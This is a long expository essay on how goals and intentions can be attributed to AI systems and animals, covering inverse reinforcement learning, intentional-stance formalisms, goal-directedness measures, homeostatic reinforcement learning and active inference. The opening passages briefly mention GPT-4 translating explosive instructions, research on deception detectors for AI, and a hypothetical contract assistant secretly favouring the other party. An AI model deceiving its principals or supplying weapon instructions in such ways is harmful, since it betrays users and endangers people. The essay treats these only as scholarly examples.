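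The last test gave an ambiguous result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have understood all along, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this as a general obstacle. It says that changing a prompt can alter what a language model believes or lead it to play a role, and it is hard to tell which has happened.

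Simpler programs may also lack the beliefs that intention requires. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a legal definition on which someone intends a result if he wants it, believes his act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A model-free program learns which actions bring reward without learning to predict their consequences. Its reward might stand in for a desire, but it is doubtful that the program has any beliefs about results. The same doubt applies to the subjective definition, because it relies on the agent's own causal model.

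In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) avoid questions about belief by scoring behaviour from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, volition, persistence and coherence, then averaging the five scores. They estimate that a hypothetical assistant for drafting contracts would score about 3, high enough to call for closer human supervision. They present the score as a proposal that still needs validation. Even a reliable score wouldn't identify what a system intends, because an assistant that secretly favoured the other party to the contract could also score 3.

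### Whose utility it is

The causal definition can distinguish people whom a utility function treats alike. Of the two civil servants who resigned rather than sign a false report, one acted on principle and the other feared being caught. If we guaranteed that nobody would discover the lie, only the principled one would still resign.

But the definition starts from a utility variable that someone has already put into the model. Suppose an air force replaces the terror bomber with a drone and stores his three numbers in its memory: 100 for victory, −30 for the deaths and −10 for the flight. The calculation is unchanged, so the drone intends the deaths as a means to victory. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' idea of intention but assesses it "at the design level", where an outcome is intentional if it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture.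 That would attribute the intention to the people who designed the drone. The causal model doesn't show which attribution is right, because the utility variable is the same whether the numbers represent the drone's own objective or the air force's.

The behavioural definition leaves out the utility variable, but the proof that it agrees with the subjective definition still assumes an agent that is optimal for some utility function. More than one such function may fit the same behaviour.

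## Whether behaviour fixes a system's goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has goals to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having them. He called this method of prediction the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes his definition of it as interpreting a thing's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. Someone who takes the physical stance instead predicts what the thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

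The intentional stance is a poor choice for a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws do so directly. The stance is more useful for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part of AlphaGo, a neural network that picks moves without searching ahead, plays well on its own. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and useful. The thermostat falls in between, because the mechanical description, "start heating when the room is too cold", is about as simple as the intentional one, "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

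On Dennett's view, a system's goals depend on which goals predict its behaviour, not on something hidden inside it. This seems much easier to formalise, but it makes it very important to know whether the behaviour fits only one goal or many.

### Working backwards to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, is the problem of finding a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. In its simplest form, it assumes that the agent behaves optimally. That assumption rules out very little, because if the reward is zero everywhere, all behaviour gets the same reward and is therefore optimal.

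Researchers soon found ways to exclude this answer. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the earliest methods looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the most. Observing behaviour in more situations also helps. If a mouse always runs to the corner with the cheese, we can move the cheese to see whether the mouse follows it. Someone who could watch an optimal agent in every kind of environment could work out its reward function up to a change of scale and an added constant, just as a utility function is defined only up to those changes.

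People are not optimal, though, and this makes the problem much worse.

### Three explanations of a cigarette

Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including the person's biases and mistakes. To explain what someone does, we need both a planner and a reward function, and we can't observe either.

Take the man who resolves to stop smoking and then lights a cigarette. Suppose that he smokes whenever he has the chance. At least three pairs of planner and reward function fit:

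| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Smokes |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Smokes |
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Smokes |

All three men smoke. The rational man wants to smoke, so he succeeds. The anti-rational man would rather abstain and fails every time, and the indifferent man has no preference. The same behaviour can therefore be a success, a failure or neither by the man's own standard.

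More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Asking him won't help either, because his answer is also behaviour, which each explanation can account for. If he says he wishes he could stop, he might still be a rational smoker who says so because it earns him sympathy.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof uses a planner (a map from reward functions to policies) that produces the observed policy no matter what reward function it receives. As a practical consequence, they show that whatever a helper does on a person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the helper's regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. Regret here is the gap between the best achievable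 return and the return the helper actually gets.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often face data that fit many explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and we usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this preference fails here. They measure a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

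1. Given a planner and a reward function, a short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") produces the behaviour. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. For example, the planner might always take the action with the highest immediate reward, while the reward function gives 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else.
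3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

Reversing both the goal and the way of acting on it in a pair adds just as little complexity, because it takes only two minus signs. Suppose a woman loves her children and mostly acts sensibly on that love. An account in which she hates them and consistently acts against her own wishes is about as simple as the correct one.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair could be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as negating a number or finding the largest number in a list, have short programs. This requirement seems fair.

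It is only a conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones, but some evidence supports it. A correct account must include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether this is a bias or an odd taste. People also disagree about what is rational. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about Allais's choices between gambles, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

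Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't distinguish a reward function from its negative. Yet people often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. The assumptions may still be true. For example, a child might be born with the correct expectation that other people go after what they want.

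### A goal for every clock

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider a more general problem, in which the observer doesn't know what sort of world the system takes itself to be in. They describe a system entirely by its inputs and outputs, using what they call a transducer. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) defines a transducer as a pair (*p*, *t*). Here *p* gives the probability of each possible next output, and *t* is a function that takes an input and a possible output and returns a new transducer for the next step. For example, a thermostat is a transducer whose inputs are temperatures and whose outputs are "on" and "off".

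A teleo-environment is a transducer that takes the system's actions as inputs and returns a sensor reading, along with a signal of success or no success that the system can't see. A system is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other behaviour is more likely to bring about at least one success. An observer may then say that the system believes it is in that environment and is trying to succeed. The teleo-environment need not resemble the real environment, since beliefs can be false.

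The most informative attribution would be one under which only one behaviour is optimal. McGregor and colleagues prove that a behaviour has such an attribution if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that the system never acts at random.

A random behaviour can't be the only optimal one. Its chance of success is an average over the fixed behaviours it chooses between, so at least one of them does just as well. For the same reason, no reward could make the foraging animal's coin toss better than both of its options.

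In the other half of the proof, we start with any deterministic behaviour and construct an environment where a single departure from it ends any further chance of success. For example, suppose a clock ticks every second. After each tick, a hidden fair coin is tossed, and heads counts as success. If the clock ever misses a tick, the tosses stop permanently. A clock that never misses a tick will succeed with probability 1. A clock that misses its fourth tick has had only three tosses, so its chance of success is 1 − (1/2)³, or 0.875. Ticking every second is therefore the only optimal behaviour, and we can consistently say that the clock wants heads and believes that one missed tick would end the tosses.

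In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow explicitly denied that clocks are purposeful, but under this theorem all clocks are. Random systems have goals too, though none that determines what they do. A roulette wheel is optimal for an environment in which success never occurs, just as any behaviour is optimal for a reward of zero. McGregor and colleagues point out that the different attributions that fit a system may have very little in common, unlike the utility functions that fit a person's preferences. They count this as a strength of their approach, because they think an observer who takes the intentional stance really does have choices about how to apply it.

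### Beliefs that depend on goals

An attribution should also make sense over time. If a system has beliefs now, we would expect it to update them on new evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. McGregor and colleagues found that this is nearly right, but that the rule needs an odd addition.

Suppose a system is trying to succeed at least once and has a 0.9 chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. If it doesn't, it enters environment Y, where action B would bring its first. It can't tell X from Y. Choosing A leaves its overall chance of success at 0.9, because A helps only if it has already succeeded, and a second success adds nothing. Choosing B raises that chance to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. An optimal system therefore always chooses B, as if it were certain that it was in Y, even though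 an onlooker would give X a probability of 0.9 and might expect it to choose A.

McGregor and colleagues call the rule that produces this certainty value-laden filtering. The system updates on what it has sensed and done, and also on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. It can't observe whether this assumption is true, and in the example it is probably false. They prove that if a system is optimal for a teleo-environment now, it will later be optimal for the same teleo-environment updated in this way.

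We can also describe the same system by changing the environment so that success happens at most once, and then the ordinary version of Bayes' rule works. On this description, the system thinks it is probably in X, where nothing it does matters any more, and chooses B in case it is in Y. So an observer can say that the system rules X out, or that it thinks X very likely, and both descriptions fit everything it will ever do. Behaviour limits which beliefs and goals can be combined to describe the system, but doesn't fix either separately.

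The results are different for systems with limited memory. In one example, a driver needs the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. He leaves too early if he always turns off and misses both exits if he never does. Without memory, his only optimal policy is to turn off with probability 0.5 at each exit, which works a quarter of the time. McGregor and colleagues show that, in their own version of the problem, no attribution to the driver updates by value-laden filtering.

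They also admit that their framework identifies which attributions are consistent, but not which are good. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by its belief that any other behaviour would be disastrous. They suspect that limits on memory and reasoning may help to separate better attributions from worse ones. The framework also cannot distinguish believing that a jar contains seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

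A follower of Dennett can reply that attributing a belief to the clock doesn't help us predict anything. We invented the environment by copying out the clock's behaviour, so we already had to know that it ticks every second. By contrast, "AlphaGo wants to win" helps us predict games that nobody has played yet. On this view, an attribution counts only if it helps us predict better than some alternative does.

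### Predicting better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's running example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right with equal probability and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1.

To score the mouse, we need a model of how an imperfect mouse would behave if it wanted cheese. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single decision, the model gives each act *d* the probability

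*q*(*d*) = exp(*β* × *U*(*d*)) / (the sum of exp(*β* × *U*) over all the available acts),

where *U*(*d*) is the act's expected utility and exp is the exponential function. The number *β* represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. With *β* = 0 the model chooses at random, and as *β* grows it gets closer to always choosing the best act. The score is

the maximum over *β* of the average of [ln *q*(*d*) − ln(1/*n*)],

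where *n* is the number of available acts and the average is over what the mouse really does. For a series of decisions, the model looks ahead and the terms add up.

For this mouse, the best value of *β* is ln 2. Then exp(*β*) = 2 and exp(−*β*) = 0.5, so the model predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2/2.5, or 0.8. The average of ln *q* is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, while chance gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two acts.

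The score sensibly stays the same if we double all the utilities or add a constant to them, and it is zero for any goal that the system can't affect. But a mouse that moves away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, with *β* = −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues suggest one could give such a mouse a negative score. This is the smoker's problem again, because the same behaviour could come from a mouse that loves cheese but chooses badly or from one that hates cheese and chooses well. Restricting *β* to positive numbers would remove the ambiguity, but only by assuming that mice tend to act on their preferences.

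MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. A program has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1, and a wind sometimes blows the program one square too far upwards. They scored each policy twice, once using the true reward function and once using the utility function that best predicted the policy, out of those a neural network could find.

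In one experiment they made the program's moves increasingly random. With 10 per cent random moves, the policy scored 2.4 on the true reward and 26.1 on the best utility function the network found. With 50 per cent, it scored 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90 per cent both scores were close to zero. In another experiment they used optimal policies and made the goal larger:

| Squares in the goal | Score on the true reward | Score on the best function found |
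|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal provides weaker evidence because more policies do well on it, so the score on the true reward mostly falls as the goal covers more squares. The other score stays high because the program always heads for the nearest goal squares, as it would if those were its only goal. When the goal is a single square, the network presumably failed to find the best function.

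MacDermott and colleagues knew the reward function in these cases because they had used it to work out the policy, yet their measure gave a higher score to a different goal whenever there was more than one goal square. Starting the program from another part of the grid might reveal the difference between the two goals. The researchers acknowledge that their score covers only the situations a system normally meets, and that a goal that predicts behaviour well in those situations may fail to do so elsewhere.

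The measure also has trouble separating ends from means. If a mouse's movements affect its hunger only by determining whether it gets the cheese, the mouse must score at least as high for seeking cheese as for seeking relief from hunger, whichever is its goal.

The measure excludes the clock's absurd goal only if the researcher chooses suitable variables. If goals can be about a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to score a language model on the text it produces. If the researcher leaves out the variable that a system is trying to influence, the score may be much too low. They therefore treat the score as a measure of evidence of goals, and warn that a low score doesn't establish that a system has none.

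### Agents and devices

Chance is a weak alternative to compare goals with, since a clock also does much better than chance. Orseau and colleagues had earlier compared goals with mechanical rules by simulating a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be an "agent", which heads for one of the balloons with occasional mistakes, or a "device", which reacts to the square in front of it and its own last move. There are 24 combinations of square and last move, and four possible responses to each, which makes about 10¹⁴ rules before allowing for random variation.

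They give the two hypotheses equal probability at the start. By Bayes' rule, after observing the triangle's moves,

probability that it is an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*),

where *G* is the probability of those moves averaged over the possible goals, and *D* is their probability averaged over the possible rules. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Agent: −ln *G* | Device: −ln *D* | More probable |
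|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 37.48 | 18.01 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 11.31 | 18.16 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 72.04 | 83.53 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 45.55 | 20.09 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 144.11 | 141.64 | Device |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, *G* is about 940 times as large as *D* (exp(18.16 − 11.31)), so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.999. Another triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards a different one. It counted as a device if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but as an agent if they could change goals.

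These verdicts match most people's intuitions, but they depend on the list of goals. Avoiding walls isn't on the list, and if it were, the triangle that turned at walls might have counted as an agent. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell agents from non-agents in this way even in principle, because every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some goal.

Orseau and colleagues consider including every goal and every rule that a computer could represent, giving less weight to those that need longer programs. But one program of fixed length can translate any agent into a device, which limits how much better the agent hypothesis can do than the device hypothesis. Penalising slow programs weakens this limit but can make almost everything look like an agent, so they suggest giving agents a handicap, whose size someone has to choose. They accept this, and present their result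 as a probability for a particular observer with particular background knowledge.

### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems of this kind that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Measures based on behaviour can fail to distinguish pursuing a goal from acting at random.
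2. There is no general way to determine exactly which goal a system has.
3. The usual models assume a single agent, and the calculations become unmanageable when agents respond to one another.
4. Looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem.
5. Different attributions of goals can be equally good, each in its own context.

They infer that a measurement of goal-directedness reveals only how well a modelling framework fits a system.

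They support the first premise by imagining a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. No route is better than any other, so we can't tell a searching mouse from a wandering one. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. But MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero when a mouse's choices make no difference to its utility, as a measure of evidence should be. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score available in such a grid. That is true, but it shows only that an empty grid is a bad place to find out whether a mouse wants cheese. Similarly, in Perry's example of someone hunting for a pin that isn't there, we could learn more about the search by putting a pin where the searcher will look.

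The second premise raises a harder problem. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, might want it now or later, and might want all of it or only the protein. One can keep adding conditions to a goal without end, and each addition gives another goal. Researchers can test for some of these differences, for example by swapping one cheese for another. If no test could separate two versions of the goal, the mouse's goal may not be that specific. That would make goals vague, but a vague matter can still be objective. For example, the Amazon is a forest regardless of who is looking at it, even though nobody knows exactly how many trees make a forest.

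For the third, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be reasoning about it in the same way. The number of calculations soon becomes enormous. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it doesn't mean the mice have no definite goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves point out that a lack of measurement isn't evidence that something doesn't exist.

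Their case against looking inside a system rests partly on an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal numbers, or weights, which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, but they acknowledge that the classifier itself may be at fault. A network's weights determine how it responds to every input, so if the two tasks produce different behaviour, the weights must contain the difference somewhere. They also argue that a mouse could learn to search for something yellow and so pursue cheese without representing cheese. This argument is better because it shows that a goal can depend partly on the mouse's surroundings, though it doesn't follow that the goal depends on the observer.

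The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the last premise, which comes from Dennett. If having a goal just means being usefully described as having it, and different descriptions are useful to different people, then there is no single right answer to measure. Someone who thinks goals are inner causes of behaviour has no reason to accept that premise. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. They would prefer to watch systems interact in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without deciding what the goals are. But a system persists in pursuing a particular result, so researchers would still have to choose which results to look for.

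### Too little evidence, or nothing to find

Many goals can fit the same behaviour, but this doesn't by itself show that goals exist only in descriptions. Two clocks can keep identical time although one has a spring and the other a battery. We can tell which is which by opening the cases, though not by watching the hands.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine a machine's internal states as well as its behaviour. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) They try to match each internal state with a set of beliefs. When an input changes the machine's state, the matching beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires, and the machine's outputs must always be optimal given those beliefs and some reward. They ask only whether such an interpretation is consistent,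 not whether it predicts better than physics would. This test can rule out attributions that behaviour alone would allow, because two machines may behave identically but pass through different internal states. It doesn't guarantee a single interpretation, though. McGregor and colleagues report that interpretations, when they exist, are not unique in the earlier theory on which this one builds, which covers beliefs but not goals.

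Internal evidence could still matter a great deal for the smoker. A man who wanted a cigarette and a man who failed to resist one may do exactly the same thing, but most of us have been in both positions and know that they are different. If so, there is a fact about which man he is, but his behaviour alone doesn't establish it. Nothing in the clock's gears corresponds to a belief that a missed tick would be a disaster, so its goal is only a way of describing the ticking. The theorems apply to both the man and the clock, so they can't show that all goals are merely ascribed. To explain why the man has a goal and the clock doesn't, we need an account of what must be true inside a system, or how it must be organised, for one attribution to be correct.

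## Goals as states a system is built to keep or expect

A rat's temperature, blood sugar and water balance stay within narrow limits, and physiologists can measure them without first deciding how to interpret its behavior. If a goal is a state that the body regulates, there may be a fact about which goals the rat has, and a reward would then be more than a number somebody chose.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014) turned this idea into a formal theory in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They revived the psychologist Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

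### Reward as a fall in drive

Each quantity that the body regulates has a set point, the level the body defends. An animal's drive is the distance of its present state from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which the outcome reduces the drive:

reward = drive before − drive after.

Suppose a system's stored energy has a set point of 10, and its drive is the distance from 10. At level 6 the drive is 4. Food worth +2 raises the level to 8 and lowers the drive to 2, so the reward is 2. At level 9 the same food raises the level to 11, which leaves the drive at 1, so the reward is 0. At level 10 the food raises the drive from 0 to 2, so the reward is −2 and eating acts as a punishment.

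With plain distance, though, food is worth 2 at level 4 as well as at level 6, while real animals work harder for food when they are hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a more general formula,

drive = (|set point₁ − level₁|ⁿ + |set point₂ − level₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*),

where *n* is greater than *m* and *m* is greater than 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of the distance. The food is then worth 36 − 16 = 20 at level 4 and 16 − 4 = 12 at level 6. If the animal at level 6 is also 4 units short of water, the food is worth only about 6, which fits evidence that one strong need suppresses others. The animal also avoids risk. At level 6, a certain +2 is worth 12, while a coin toss between +4 and nothing is worth 8 on average.

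### The proof and the data

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward and staying close to the set point come to the same thing. Their proof covers courses of action that end at the set point, and it rests on the equation

discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − *γ*) × discounted drive,

where *γ* is the discount factor and the discounted drive adds up the drives after each step. Suppose an animal at level 6 can reach 10 in two steps, with *γ* = 0.9 and plain distance as the drive. It could go to 8 and then 10, for a reward of 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. Or it could fast until it reached 4 and then feast, for −2 + 0.9 × 6 = 3.4. The discounted drives are 2 and 6, so the course with more reward has less deviation. Without discounting both rewards would total 4, because every rise in drive cancels against a later fall.

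They conclude that animals must discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable. This conclusion depends on defining reward as a *change* in drive. If an animal were instead punished at every step by an amount equal to its current drive, it would avoid the fast without discounting. The theorem shows that two descriptions of an objective agree, but only evidence from animals can show that animals have that objective.

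Some good evidence comes from an experiment published in 1980. Each day, rats got a distinctive cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, which a thermostat that reacts only to present deviations from its set temperature can't do. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns to do it, because warming up early reduces the total deviation.

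In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Water by either route satisfied their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by supposing that animals estimate the fall in drive from taste, without waiting for digestion. Saccharin would then be attractive because its sweetness makes animals overestimate how much it will reduce their drive.

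Experimenters already knew these results, and the simulations have adjustable parameters, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. One of the theory's predictions is that if each press of a lever suddenly delivers less food, an animal should respond with a short burst of presses. A later paper, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, applies the theory to the brain's response to the taste of salt. But Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that the theory doesn't yet cover rewards that aren't tied to a regulated quantity, such as company or novelty, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young.

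### Which set point an animal has

To model binge eating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus to the reward for very tasty food. Suppose the drive is the square of the distance from a set point of 10, and a tasty food raises the energy level by 2 and carries a bonus of 4. At level 10, eating it raises the drive by 4, but the bonus offsets this, so eating is no longer a punishment and the animal tends to end up above its set point.

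They show that two other descriptions give exactly the same rewards. In the first, there is no bonus and the set point is 11. In the second, the set point is 10, but the animal senses its energy as one unit lower than it is. When the animal overeats, it hits its target under the first description and misses it under the second. This is the same problem as the smoker's, although here a physiologist could at least look for the faulty signal.

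Some researchers doubt that bodies have set points. They think body weight, for instance, settles where opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that a drive function can still describe such a system if its set point is defined as wherever the system settles. The mathematics then still applies, but the set point is much less informative about goals, because by the same definition a cup of coffee that settles at room temperature has one too.

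### Surprise and free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle replaces distance from a set point with improbability. In information theory, the surprise of an observation is −ln *p*, where *p* is the observation's probability under some model. An observation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 has 4.61. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) points out that a high surprise value doesn't mean that anyone feels surprised.

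In Friston's theory, the model describes the states and sensations typical of a particular kind of creature. Being on dry land is surprising for a fish, meaning improbable under the model, because fish are hardly ever there. Keramati and Gutkin treat drive as a form of surprise by making a level's probability proportional to exp(−drive). If the set point is 10 and drive is simply the distance from it, level 6 is about 55 times less probable than level 10.

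A creature usually can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every hidden cause that might have produced its sensations. It can more easily work with another quantity, variational free energy:

free energy = surprise + the gap between its beliefs and those that Bayes' rule would give it.

Free energy is never less than surprise. A creature can reduce its free energy by revising its beliefs, which brings it closer to surprise, or by acting to change what it senses. Someone who feels cold in bed can work out that the blanket has slipped, and then pull it up. *Active inference* is the theory that treats perception and action this way.

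### Preferences written as probabilities

To choose between plans, an agent has to consider sensations it hasn't had yet. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the usual formula:

expected free energy = −(average of ln *p*\*(*o*)) − expected information gain.

Here *o* is a future observation, and the average uses the agent's forecast of what it would observe under each plan. The preferred distribution *p*\* gives high probability to observations the agent is disposed to seek. The information gain measures how much the agent expects its beliefs about hidden facts to change. The agent picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

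Suppose a man wants a good cup of coffee. At his usual café, 70 per cent of the cups are good, and he has nothing left to learn about the place. He thinks a new café is equally likely to make only good coffee or only bad coffee. He would learn which from one cup, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

| Preferred probability of a good cup and a bad cup | Known café | New café |
|---|---|---|
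| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.76 | 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 2.07 | 3.45 − 0.69 = 2.76 |

He tries the new café under the first preference and goes to the one he knows under the second. The preferred distribution represents both what he wants and how strongly he wants it compared with how much he wants information.

Theorists often call this preferred distribution an expectation, which is misleading if it suggests a forecast. The man forecasts a good cup with probability 0.7 at the café he knows, whatever his preferred distribution is. The formula uses both, but only the forecast is supposed to match the facts about the cafés.

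### How this relates to reward

We can turn any reward function *R* into a preferred distribution by setting

*p*\*(*o*) = exp(*β* × *R*(*o*)) / (the sum of exp(*β* × *R*) over all observations).

If a good cup has a reward of 1 and a bad cup 0, the two rows of the table correspond to *β* = 2.2 and *β* = 6.9. Wei shows that the agent then in effect maximizes reward plus 1/*β* times the information gain, much like an agent with a curiosity reward added by an engineer. If *β* is too low, gathering information can distract the agent from its task.

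A low *β* can even make an agent choose the worse of two options. When an agent can see the whole state of the world, expected free energy measures only how far the forecast distribution is from the preferred one. Suppose a man's preferred probabilities are 0.9 for good coffee and 0.1 for bad, and he can buy a machine that always makes good coffee or one that makes nine good cups in ten. The second machine matches his preference exactly and scores 0, while the perfect machine scores 0.11. Lower scores are better, so he should buy the worse machine. If his preferred probabilities were 0.999 and 0.001, he should buy the perfect one.

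Da Costa and colleagues prove that this difference disappears as *β* grows without limit. The standard version of active inference then chooses the actions with the most expected reward, but only when it plans one step ahead. When it plans further ahead, it can choose actions with less expected reward, because it gives weight to later actions that the agent wouldn't choose once it got there. A recursive version, which assumes the agent will also choose well later, maximizes expected reward over any finite number of steps. The proofs require the agent to know how its actions affect the world and to draw exact inferences from what it observes.

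Wei starts with an agent that maximizes reward as well as possible under uncertainty. Such an agent seeks information whenever that will help it get reward later. An agent that plans as if it will never learn anything misses these opportunities, and Wei proves that adding information gain to its objective, as active inference does, recovers part of the lost reward. The theorem compares upper bounds on the loss under strong assumptions, so it doesn't guarantee that active inference does better in every case.

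These results make active inference a credible way to plan. They also mean that writing a preference as a probability doesn't make it any less assigned, because an engineer who chose *R* also chose *p*\*.

### Where the expectations come from

In a simulation, a modeller specifies the set point or the preferred distribution, but defenders of the theory are thinking of organisms, for which nobody specifies either. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversion to dehydration as an example of a prior belief that natural selection may have supplied, and adds that animals can learn others. Keramati and Gutkin likewise suggest that evolution determines the set points.

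This removes the designer, but evolution could equally have selected an animal's reward function. A better argument is that a set point matters to the animal that has it. Raising a thermostat's setting from 20 degrees to 30 doesn't harm the thermostat, whereas a rat whose temperature set point moved to 46 degrees would die. But the equations don't represent this difference. Under the formula, the rat would receive reward as it warmed to 46 degrees, and reaching that temperature would count as perfect success. The drive function omits the facts about the rat's body that make 46 degrees bad for it, although the modeller knows them.

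### The dark room

If living things minimize surprise, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unpredictable would happen to them. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith recently repeated this objection and concluded that perception and action must have purposes beyond reducing surprise.

The standard reply is that surprise is always relative to a model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that human beings don't expect to spend long periods in dark rooms, though bats might. If a woman's model gives an hour in the dark a probability of 0.01, each such hour has a surprise of 4.61 nats, however easily she could have predicted it. A prisoner in a dark cell can be certain that tomorrow will be dark and still be in a highly surprising state, because surprise here is measured against his preferred distribution, not his forecast.

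This answers the objection as stated. However, it does so by putting the woman's aversion to dark rooms into her model, so we can no longer predict from the principle alone what she will seek. If a man shuts himself away in the dark for months, we could say either that darkness is typical in his model and he is doing well, or that he has the ordinary human model and is failing by it. We need an independent way to find out which model is his.

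Another reply is that people leave the dark room because they optimistically believe they will find information and other good things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that a creature that seeks out dark rooms would be optimistic in the same sense, since it also expects to reach its typical states. Optimism therefore doesn't explain why one creature prefers light and another prefers darkness.

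### Curiosity and control without a target

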